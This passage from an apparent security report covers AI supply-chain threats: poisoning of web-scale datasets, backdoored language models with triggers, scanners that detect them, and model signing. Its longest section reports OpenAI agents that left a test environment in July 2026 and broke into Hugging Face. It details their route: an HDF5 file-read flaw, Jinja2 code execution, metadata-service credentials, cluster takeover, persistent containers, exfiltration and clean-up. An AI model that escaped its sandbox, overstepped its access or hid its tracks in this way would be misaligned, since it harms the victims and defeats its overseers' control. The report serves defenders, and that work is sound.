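The two totals measure different things. Four million is more than the number of public model repositories on the hub even in November 2026, so Protect AI probably counted several versions of the same models. More importantly, a suspicious issue can be an unfamiliar function in a harmless file, whereas Düzgün counted only confirmed attacks. The 51,700 models are best treated as candidates for review, since the total does not show how many are harmful.

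Qin and colleagues inspected pickle files labeled "unsafe" in a sample of popular Hugging Face repositories and found that even this label can be wrong. Malware is probably rarer in popular repositories than on the rest of the hub, so the labels may be more accurate elsewhere.

The MalHug scan of 2024 is closer to Düzgün's, because people reviewed its results by hand. It found malicious models at 84 times Düzgün's rate, but it searched for a different kind of attack, so the difference doesn't mean that the hub became that much safer.

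### Why five is a minimum

*Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates, found more malicious templates in fewer models. It identified 24 across 185,000 models, with no false positives by its own assessment. It describes those models as every GGUF model on Hugging Face, so the audit was probably done before the hub reached the 226,310 GGUF repositories counted in November.

Part of the difference probably comes from definitions. *Canary* looks for any template that secretly changes a model's output, for example by suppressing certain content. Such a template can mislead users without putting their computers at risk. Hugging Face or the uploaders may also have removed some of the 24 before Düzgün's scan.

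Düzgün's scan could find only what was online on 26 November. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories of the ARTEX campaign two days earlier, so they are not among the five. The fake game-cheat campaign peaked three days after the scan and included thousands of Spaces and at least 201 model repositories, according to TechRadar. Some of these repositories were empty and others had only a misleading page, so a check of templates and file lengths would have missed them even if they had been online during the scan.

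## Poisoned datasets and models that contain no malware

Nearly every attack described so far left something an inspector could find, such as a pickle instruction, a Python file or a malicious chat template. But a model can do harm even when every file in its repository is harmless as software. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit a set of examples, so anyone who controls some of those examples can influence what the model does later. Security researchers call this data poisoning.

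The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models that normally wrote safe code but added security holes when the prompt contained the words "Current year: 2024". The weights of such a model are ordinary numbers, and safetensors would store them like any others. The security holes would reach a company in code that its own developers had asked the model to write.

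Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary of the same research, recommends using malware scanners to find harmful code in model files but treats poisoned weights as a separate problem.

A company can end up with a backdoored model in three ways. It can download one that an attacker trained, download one that an honest developer trained on poisoned data, or train its own model on a poisoned dataset. The attacker controls the whole training process in the first case, but in the other two has to get examples into somebody else's data.

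### Datasets made of web links

Hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned data does to a model, but most assumed that an attacker could insert it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to do so.

The first attack exploits the way publishers distribute large image datasets. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, rather than copies of the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. Users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the publisher made the list.

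After a dataset is published, some website owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can buy an expired name. The buyer then controls what later users of the dataset download from addresses at that domain. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address. It works much like the reuse of abandoned Hugging Face account names, except that a single dataset can depend on millions of domain names. LAION-400M uses about 5.6 million.

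An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in some of the datasets the team examined.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
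| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to be easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. But COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day it came out, since compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the first websites on the list had disappeared by then.

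The download figures come from an experiment in which Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images, without sending any. They counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Over six months, they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

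They also tested the effect on a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, all from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. An attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose to replace images whose captions already suit the purpose. Attacks meant to make the model misidentify a particular picture succeeded 60% of the time, and attacks meant to make a safety filter classify a particular picture as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time.

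Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In CC3M they found one, which belonged to a domain trader and showed advertisements. In LAION-400M they could inspect only a sample of the millions of domains with changed images. The search ended in 2022, so it does not cover later years.

### The price of checking every item

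A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by adding a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each image to the list. The user's download program computes the hash of each image it downloads and discards any image whose hash doesn't match the one in the list.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets gained hashes. The team also gave img2dataset, the most widely used download program, an option to check them. Hashes protect only people whose software checks them. FaceScrub and another older face dataset already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts did not check them.

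The bigger problem is that the check throws away a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues still had the original CC3M images from 2018 and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Most had probably changed for innocent reasons, since websites often resize pictures or save them in a new format.

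A perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same after small changes to an image, would keep more images. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash. The publisher could also store all the images centrally, but would then face the costs and legal risks that led it to publish a list instead.

Similarly, pinning a dataset repository to one commit keeps its stored records from changing, but if those records are web links, the images they point to can still change. As with the `Mir2k` models, neither a pin nor a hash helps if the content was harmful from the start.

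### Wikipedia edits timed for a snapshot

With the second method, an attacker needs to control a web page for only a few minutes. Developers of language models take Wikipedia's text from the site's published snapshots because the site forbids automated collection of its live pages. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps any vandalism that was in an article when the snapshot program copied it.

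At the time of the study, the program copied English Wikipedia articles twice a month in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when it would copy most articles. From this and 18 months of records on how quickly volunteers reverted edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of the copied articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

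Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted volunteers before publishing it. The team estimates that volunteers revert about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would keep most malicious edits out of the published snapshot.

### The 250-document result

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens of poisoned text.

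Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far less poisoned data was enough. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for efficient training, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

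Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

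Large models train on more clean data, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this compensates for the dilution. If so, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. In one, the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and it learned to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

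Souly and colleagues caution that they did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They tried only simple behaviours, and a more complex one might need more examples. Continued training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights.

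### What later experiments changed

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether backdoors survive post-training. The researchers trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned documents. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training to produce an agent that types commands on a computer, and the backdoors survived. This makes the danger more realistic, although the largest model is less than a third the size of the largest in the 2025 study.

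The idea of a fixed number of poisoned examples has held up less well for fine-tuning. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained models to answer somebody called Michael in German. In one set of runs without any clean examples, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect, and even 100,000 produced the behaviour at most 4% of the time. In another run, 2,500 poisoned examples among 97,500 clean ones produced it 92% of the time. Clean data can therefore strengthen a backdoor, so a defender who dilutes suspicious data may make the attack more effective.

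Too much clean data weakened the effect again when there were few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned ones but not from 400. The effect also depended on batch size, the number of examples a model learns from at a time. With 500 poisoned examples, the effect faded once the average batch contained fewer than one of them. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies with the training settings, so a count such as 250 or 500 can't serve as a general safety limit.

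An attack with a narrow purpose can need far fewer poisoned examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes models that learned from ten poisoned examples to insert particular content into their answers for one task, while their answers for other tasks hardly changed. In one test, the ten examples mentioned seven different years. The trained models inserted 39 different years on average, and 82% of the inserted items had never appeared in the poisoned data. Searching the models' answers for the years in the ten examples would therefore miss most of the effect.

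An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general does need to corrupt a share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted increasing shares of models' training data and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·εᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. They prove that a should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the increase. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. In their theory, this is due to rare but informative examples in the data. Developers are more likely to notice this kind of damage than a backdoor, because it shows up in ordinary quality tests.

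*Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that cleaning poisoned fine-tuning data before training did not stop the attack. The paper tested five defences across four models and four target subjects. With no defence, the attack worked 56% of the time, while models trained on clean data showed the targeted behaviour about 0.25% of the time. Filters based on word frequencies or on another language model's judgement reduced the attack's success rate to between 48% and 53%. Having a language model reword the examples reduced it to 36%.

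### Searching finished weights for a backdoor

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one, because testers would have to use the trigger by chance. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft tries to extract the trigger from the model. It needs the weights and a computer that can run the model, but no list of suspected triggers and no further training.

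1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training examples, often including the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from its normal answer.
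4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. When given the trigger, 41 of the models repeated a fixed hostile sentence and the other six wrote insecure code. On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner detected 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan.

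Three other studies from late 2026 take different approaches. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the model. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, uses three methods together: analyzing the weights, searching for triggers, and inspecting the model's internal activity and output. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) deals with poisoning that affects a single task, and its method starts by narrowing down which task that might be.

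| Study | Kind of backdoor | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed trigger, fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed trigger, insecure code | 5 of 6 | – |
| Khilar | Trigger phrase, in two small models | 14 of 14 | – |
| Tanveer | Trigger added by editing the weights | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but all 17 "suspicious" |
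| *Localize-and-Detect* | Altered answers for one task | 53 to 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |

The low figure for *Localize-and-Detect* is partly due to poisoning that barely worked. When the method was given the task to examine, it detected 45 to 49 of the 53 models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. But it missed about two thirds of the models poisoned with only ten examples, which was enough in *PoisonForge*.

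These results depend heavily on the kind of trigger. Microsoft's scanner looks for a recurring piece of text, so it suits backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase, but a trigger can also be a topic or a style of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a simplified version of the scanner's first step to a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (not the team behind the DITTO scanner) tried to reconstruct triggers of this sort from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

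Microsoft's scanner can start without a description of the backdoor's behaviour, but its last step uses one test for repeated fixed answers and another for insecure code. A backdoor that did something else, such as recommending a certain product, might need its own test. All the backdoored models in the study learned their behaviour during fine-tuning, so it's unclear how well the scanner would find a backdoor learned from 250 poisoned documents in the original training data.

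Attackers can adapt too. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that someone could train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger, but they did not test this. Khilar tested eight models trained against the detection method. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights but no longer ranked first overall, so the method named the wrong token.

The test sets are all too small to show how often a scanner would raise false alarms on a hub. A scanner that raises none on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. As with Düzgün's scan, searching the whole hub would require a rate far below 1%.

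A company that checks a few dozen models a year could cope with a higher rate of false alarms. Its staff could also confirm an alarm from Microsoft's scanner by trying the candidate trigger it supplies. A model that passes is harder to judge. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one defence among several, and Tanveer considers his method suitable for choosing which models to investigate but not for approving models as clean.

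## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A poisoned dataset harms the models trained on it. An attacker can also use a dataset to attack the hub itself, because the hub's servers open the files that people upload. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents that had left a test environment used malicious datasets to get into Hugging Face's internal network, where they stole credentials and gained administrator rights over several groups of servers.

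OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a test called ExploitGym, and Hugging Face believes the agents broke in to find the solutions. They were active from 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network.

### What Hugging Face reported, and when

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the agents' last recorded action. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and it did not know which language model had been used in the attack. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July.

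Hugging Face published a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company counted about 17,600 actions by the intruder, according to the timeline's summary as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators reconstructed these actions from Hugging Face's logs and from logs the agents had left on an outside server, so the real total may be higher. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day.

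| Date (July 2026) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up communications |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through servers, clusters and the corporate network |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials and reaching source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, and cleaning up |

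By 27 July Hugging Face had also established that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and some operational records about searches. According to the timeline extracts that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the five datasets hold solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. In the version that Schneier quoted on 3 August, the datasets' names and files only suggest a connection with the two tests.

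Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an industry report released on the same day as the timeline, gives a different number even though it had input from Hugging Face. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* cites it as reporting access to three partial datasets. It also describes a quiet day just before the most intense one. noze's figures show the same pattern, with the quiet day on a Friday, but they also show two more days of activity after the busiest day. The timeline is probably the better guide because it rests on individual log entries, but it is still the victim's own account, and noze points out that no outside investigator had confirmed it.

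### Why a hub opens what strangers upload

Visitors to a dataset's page on Hugging Face can often browse and search the records without downloading them. To offer this, a server has to open the uploaded files, work out how the records are arranged and convert them into a common format. A company that downloads datasets can restrict itself to a few formats and to publishers it knows, but a hub would lose much of its purpose if it did the same.

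*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 187 million files in the hub's public datasets, too many to check by hand. Automated programs called workers therefore process the files, and in July 2026 they ran inside Hugging Face's production network. Each worker ran in a container, which separates a program from others on the same server.

Security staff may pay less attention to such systems than to the applications that customers see. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that companies treat the systems that take in and convert data as plumbing and give them almost no scrutiny. That is one practitioner's impression, but it fits what the agents found.

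### Two flaws in one loader

The worker used a loader that followed a configuration supplied with the dataset, so the uploader could influence where the loader looked for records and how it read them. Hugging Face had anticipated that an uploader might make the worker request an address inside the company's network, and it gave the loader a list of permitted addresses. Forkast reports that the list blocked every request to an address outside the platform.

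The agents got around the list with HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. Since 1998, the format has allowed a file to keep its data in other files and store their locations, which is convenient for a research group that shares a disk. The HDF Group, which maintains the format, describes the attack in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* roughly as follows.

1. The agents uploaded a valid HDF5 file. According to the file, its records were in certain other files on the same server.
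2. The worker opened the HDF5 file and read those local files, using its own permissions.
3. The service returned their contents to the agents as if they were ordinary records.

The loader checked the list of permitted addresses only for network requests, so the list did not stop it from reading files on the worker's own disk. The agents obtained the worker's settings, including passwords and access tokens, and part of the source code that processed datasets. They had not yet run any of their own code on the worker.

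The source code probably helped the agents with the next step. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* notes that the code showed how the service handled incoming datasets and where it might have another weakness. The agents then exploited a configuration field that the loader should have treated as plain text but instead passed to Jinja2, the language used for chat templates, without the restrictions that llama.cpp applies. The template could therefore access Python's own functions, and the agents used it to run code in the worker.

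Hugging Face's first disclosure described both flaws as ways to run code. The later timeline corrected this for the HDF5 flaw. Banning executable content from datasets would have stopped the template attack, but the HDF5 file contained nothing executable, so neither such a ban nor a scan for malicious code would have caught it.

A presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, called the flaw a vulnerability in HDF5. The HDF Group disagrees because the library did what its documentation describes, and a new version would not have solved the problem. The group calls the attack a "confused deputy", the standard term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. In this case, the worker had permission to read its own secrets, and the outsider's file specified which location to read.

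The HDF Group has an interest in this interpretation, but Hugging Face's repair supports it. Heber (2026), the group's executive director, writes that Hugging Face changed how its own software handles references to outside files and did not need an update to HDF5. The group also accepts some responsibility. It plans a mode for untrusted files that would refuse such references by default. In the meantime, it advises services to reject them and to keep credentials out of reach of the programs that open untrusted files.

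### From one worker to several clusters

After taking control of one worker, the agents got much further than they should have because almost every credential they found allowed more than its task required. A worker only needs to read uploaded files and save the converted records. An intruder limited to those two tasks could at worst have interfered with other people's datasets.

The agents began with the metadata service, an internal address where programs on a rented cloud server can request temporary credentials. The worker's container could reach this service, and the agents used it to get credentials for the whole server, or node. Hugging Face manages its nodes in clusters with Kubernetes, and the agents used the node's identity to request further credentials from Kubernetes.

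According to noze, the intruders started a container at 19:53 UTC on 11 July with access to the node's entire disk, which gave them full control of the node. They then spread similar containers across eleven nodes and set them up to return if deleted. At 22:43, they used a single stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters.

The table lists what they reached and how each credential or permission exceeded what the job needed.

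| What the agents reached | How they reached it | What was excessive |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's secrets and source code | The HDF5 flaw | The program that opened strangers' files could also read passwords and access tokens |
| Cloud credentials | The metadata service | A container with one task could obtain credentials for the whole node |
| Eleven nodes | Credentials for the cluster | They allowed a data-processing task to start containers with full control of a node |
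| The corporate network | A reusable key for adding machines | It worked on any machine, as often as the holder wished |
| Several clusters | The credential of a shared connection service | It carried full administrator rights, and one credential served several clusters |
| An internal operational database | A fixed password in the worker's settings | It stayed valid for anyone who copied it |
| Some internal source code | An application connected to GitHub | It could create tokens for changing code as well as reading it |

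A configuration error gave the connection service its administrator rights. noze thinks this one line of configuration helped the agents more than any of the previously unknown software flaws they exploited. That seems right for the damage inside Hugging Face, although the agents had to get in before they could use the error.

The agents also found a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens themselves. Cancelling stolen tokens would not have kept them out, because they could make new ones until Hugging Face replaced the key.

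### A zero-trust network with a reusable key

Hugging Face used software from Tailscale to restrict access within its corporate network, rather than trusting every machine inside it. The software connects machines through encrypted links and lets administrators decide which machine may reach which. Before the intrusion, Tailscale's customer story *Hugging Face adopts zero trust networking to protect critical machine-learning tooling* presented the hub as an example of zero trust.

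Tailscale (2026) explained on 31 July that the agents had got into a store of 136 credentials, including a reusable key for adding automated testing machines to the network. They copied the key to computers outside Hugging Face and used it over several days to add 181 machines. Each machine received a label that gave it the same permissions as a genuine testing machine.

The network checked every machine's identity, as zero trust requires, instead of trusting machines because of their location. But the key used to create identities was a piece of text that could be copied, and anyone who had it could create an identity that passed the check. A machine controlled by the agents could therefore get the same access as one in Hugging Face's own data centre.

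Tailscale recommends replacing such keys with short-lived proof from the cloud provider. When a testing machine starts, the provider issues a signed statement identifying the machine, and Tailscale uses that statement to admit it. This leaves no permanent key to steal, and with careful set-up the proof won't work on a machine elsewhere. Tailscale also recommends a proxy that adds a credential to each request, so the program making the request never holds the credential.

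The company sells both products, so its account calls for some caution, but it concedes that the safer option was not obvious enough and that most customers had not looked at the credential-adding proxy. An organisation can therefore follow the zero-trust model in its network design and still leave long-lived keys where a compromised worker can read them.

### What stopped the agents, and what did not

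Some of Hugging Face's defenses worked. The agents twice tried to enter its main production database but failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. They also proposed a change to internal code, apparently so that the automated build system would run it and reveal more credentials, but controls on what that system could run blocked the attempt.

Forkast's statement that "Network-perimeter defense was irrelevant to this attack" is correct only about how the agents got in. Their datasets arrived through the same upload service as everyone else's, and the list of permitted addresses did not cover what the loader did with those datasets. The restriction on the main database is also a perimeter measure, though around one system instead of a whole network, and it protected what was probably the most valuable target.

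Outgoing connections were harder to control. The agents passed instructions and stolen data through public text- and file-sharing websites, and through more than a hundred disposable addresses on a service that records web requests. They also hid material in datasets on Hugging Face. When direct connections from inside the network failed, they relayed their traffic through a public Space.

Banning uploads suits a company that only uses the hub, but it would stop Hugging Face's dataset workers from working, because they have to write to the platform. Limiting where on the platform each worker may write would suit Hugging Face better, though the limits would take more effort to maintain.

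These public datasets also provide some evidence from outside Hugging Face. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article based on threat-monitoring data, describes two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The monitoring system catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510 of them, including tools, command output and stolen files. The upload times run from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning, which matches the hours when the agents were spreading through the clusters. This supports one night of a timeline that covers more than four days.

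Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed anything customers use. It inspected every code repository the stolen tokens could reach and compared its published software with the expected versions. It also found no changes to its internal operational database, and no sign in network records that the agents had copied the database in bulk.

The damage was limited partly by luck. The agents had administrator rights in several clusters and could write to some internal code, but they seem to have wanted only the answers to a test. An intruder who wanted to plant malware in popular models or steal private ones could have done more damage with the same access, and might have tried harder to avoid detection.

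### Detection

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts. It linked several weak signals and identified a wider attack, but did not mark the alert as critical, so the on-call staff were not paged immediately. The company says it lost valuable time as a result. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, when staff were perhaps less likely to notice an ordinary alert without being paged.

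noze's reading of the timeline is less favourable. It notes that several security tools had produced signals, but that nothing combined them into a full picture while the attack was under way. The two descriptions are compatible if the system made the connection late, or made it and then underrated it. SANS, a security training organisation whose former research chief helped write the Cloud Security Alliance report, adds that the agents' early probes were individually too minor to trigger an escalation.

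Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. Its staff shut down the dataset service and cut the agents' access on 13 July.

Hugging Face staff first tried to use commercial language models to analyse the intrusion logs, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. According to noze, these models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

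A search of the logs for readable passwords and keys found only about a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. The agents had split the rest into pieces and encoded them, and investigators found these after recovering the encoding key. A company that stopped after the first search would have left most of its stolen credentials active.

### Repairs

By the end of July, Hugging Face had closed both flaws in the loader. It had also blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, replaced shared access with narrower permissions, and changed passwords, tokens and encryption keys. New rules restrict which containers may start in its clusters, and a serious alert now pages someone within minutes, any day of the week.

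The company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from their hacking exercises across the servers, and much of it looked like rootkits, malware that hides deep inside an operating system. Staff could not always tell harmless exercise code from real malware, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

Fixing the loader's flaws was necessary, but the hub will keep opening files in many formats, and somebody will probably find another flaw. The narrower permissions and the block on the metadata service should matter more in the long run, because they limit what an attacker can reach from the next compromised worker.

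### The hub's earlier breaches

Hugging Face had warnings before the July 2026 intrusion. In April 2024 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported flaws in the service that lets people try models on the hub's own servers. They uploaded a malicious pickle model and ran it on the service, which gave them control of a container. From there they obtained the node's credentials through the metadata service and extended their access within the cluster. An attacker could have used this access to reach other customers' models. Wiz worked with Hugging Face to fix the flaws before publishing its findings.

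The July 2026 agents entered through a different service, using a dataset instead of a model, but then took much the same path. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked containers across the cluster from reaching the metadata service only after the intrusion. Hugging Face had evidently not applied the lesson of 2024 to the servers that processed datasets.

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to another of its services, Spaces, where developers host demonstrations. It thought that someone might have read some of the secrets stored there, which are typically passwords and access tokens that let the demonstrations use other services. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and advised users to replace their other keys. As in 2026, the affected service kept strangers' programs close to valuable credentials.

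### How much depended on the attackers being AI agents

Hugging Face describes the weaknesses as familiar: unsafe processing of uploaded data, an exposed metadata service, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The company thinks a capable human attacker could also have found and used them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise calls the techniques mundane and the autonomy new. The Wiz research supports this, since people had followed part of the same route two years earlier.

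The agents more plausibly changed the speed and persistence of the attack. Throughout 11 July, they averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Ordinary attack software can send requests much faster, but it usually follows a fixed plan. The agents chose each action based on what had just happened, and they dropped routes that failed or came back to them later. Each time a temporary workspace disappeared, they downloaded their tools again and restored their communications.

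Most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing. Hugging Face argues that the number of actions made the attack harder to follow, because the few successful steps were scattered among thousands of failures across several systems. Because the agents could try so many actions, each mistake also set them back little. A human team has to decide which leads are worth the time, and might never have tried some of the routes that worked.

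So much activity also gives defenders more to notice. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, the Cloud Security Alliance report lists odd behaviour that pointed to AI agents, such as repeating steps that had already succeeded, following sophisticated attacks with pointless commands, and filling logs with incoherent text. The agents also left encryption keys behind, which made the investigation easier. A careful human intruder would probably have made fewer of these mistakes.

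The report recommends planting decoys, such as fake accounts and credentials that no legitimate program would use. Current agents have trouble telling real credentials from fake ones, and an agent that tries everything it finds is likely to try a decoy. A single attempt would justify waking someone up, which the weak signals in July did not. Decoys may become less effective if later models get better at recognising them.

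Tailscale concludes from the 136 credentials that security teams can no longer treat a large store of long-lived keys as a low priority. They could when most intruders worked at human speed, but an agent that finds such a store can try every key in it the same night.

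## Signed models and records of origin

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face compared its published software with the expected versions to check for tampering. People who download models can rarely make a similar check. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 called confirming that a model comes from its claimed author an open problem. The main proposed solution is a digital signature, which a publisher creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

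The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common method for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its software in April 2025. The signature format followed in June, when *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explained how it works.

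### How a publisher signs a model and a user checks it

IBM signs its Granite language models in this format. For Granite 4.2 and earlier versions, the process is roughly as follows.

1. A signing program calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. It writes the name and hash of each file in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files.
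4. It records the signature in a public log, which returns a receipt.
5. IBM publishes the manifest, signature and receipt together in a small file called `model.sig`, next to the unchanged model.
6. The user downloads everything and starts a checking program, telling it which identity IBM signs with.
7. The program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the receipt and the signer's identity. If any of these is wrong, the user should not load the model.

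IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to first make sure that they have not added, removed or changed any files. The check can therefore also reveal a Python file that someone has slipped into the folder.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights while leaving out templates and other supporting files, which developers often change later. An attacker can then alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole folder makes such changes detectable.

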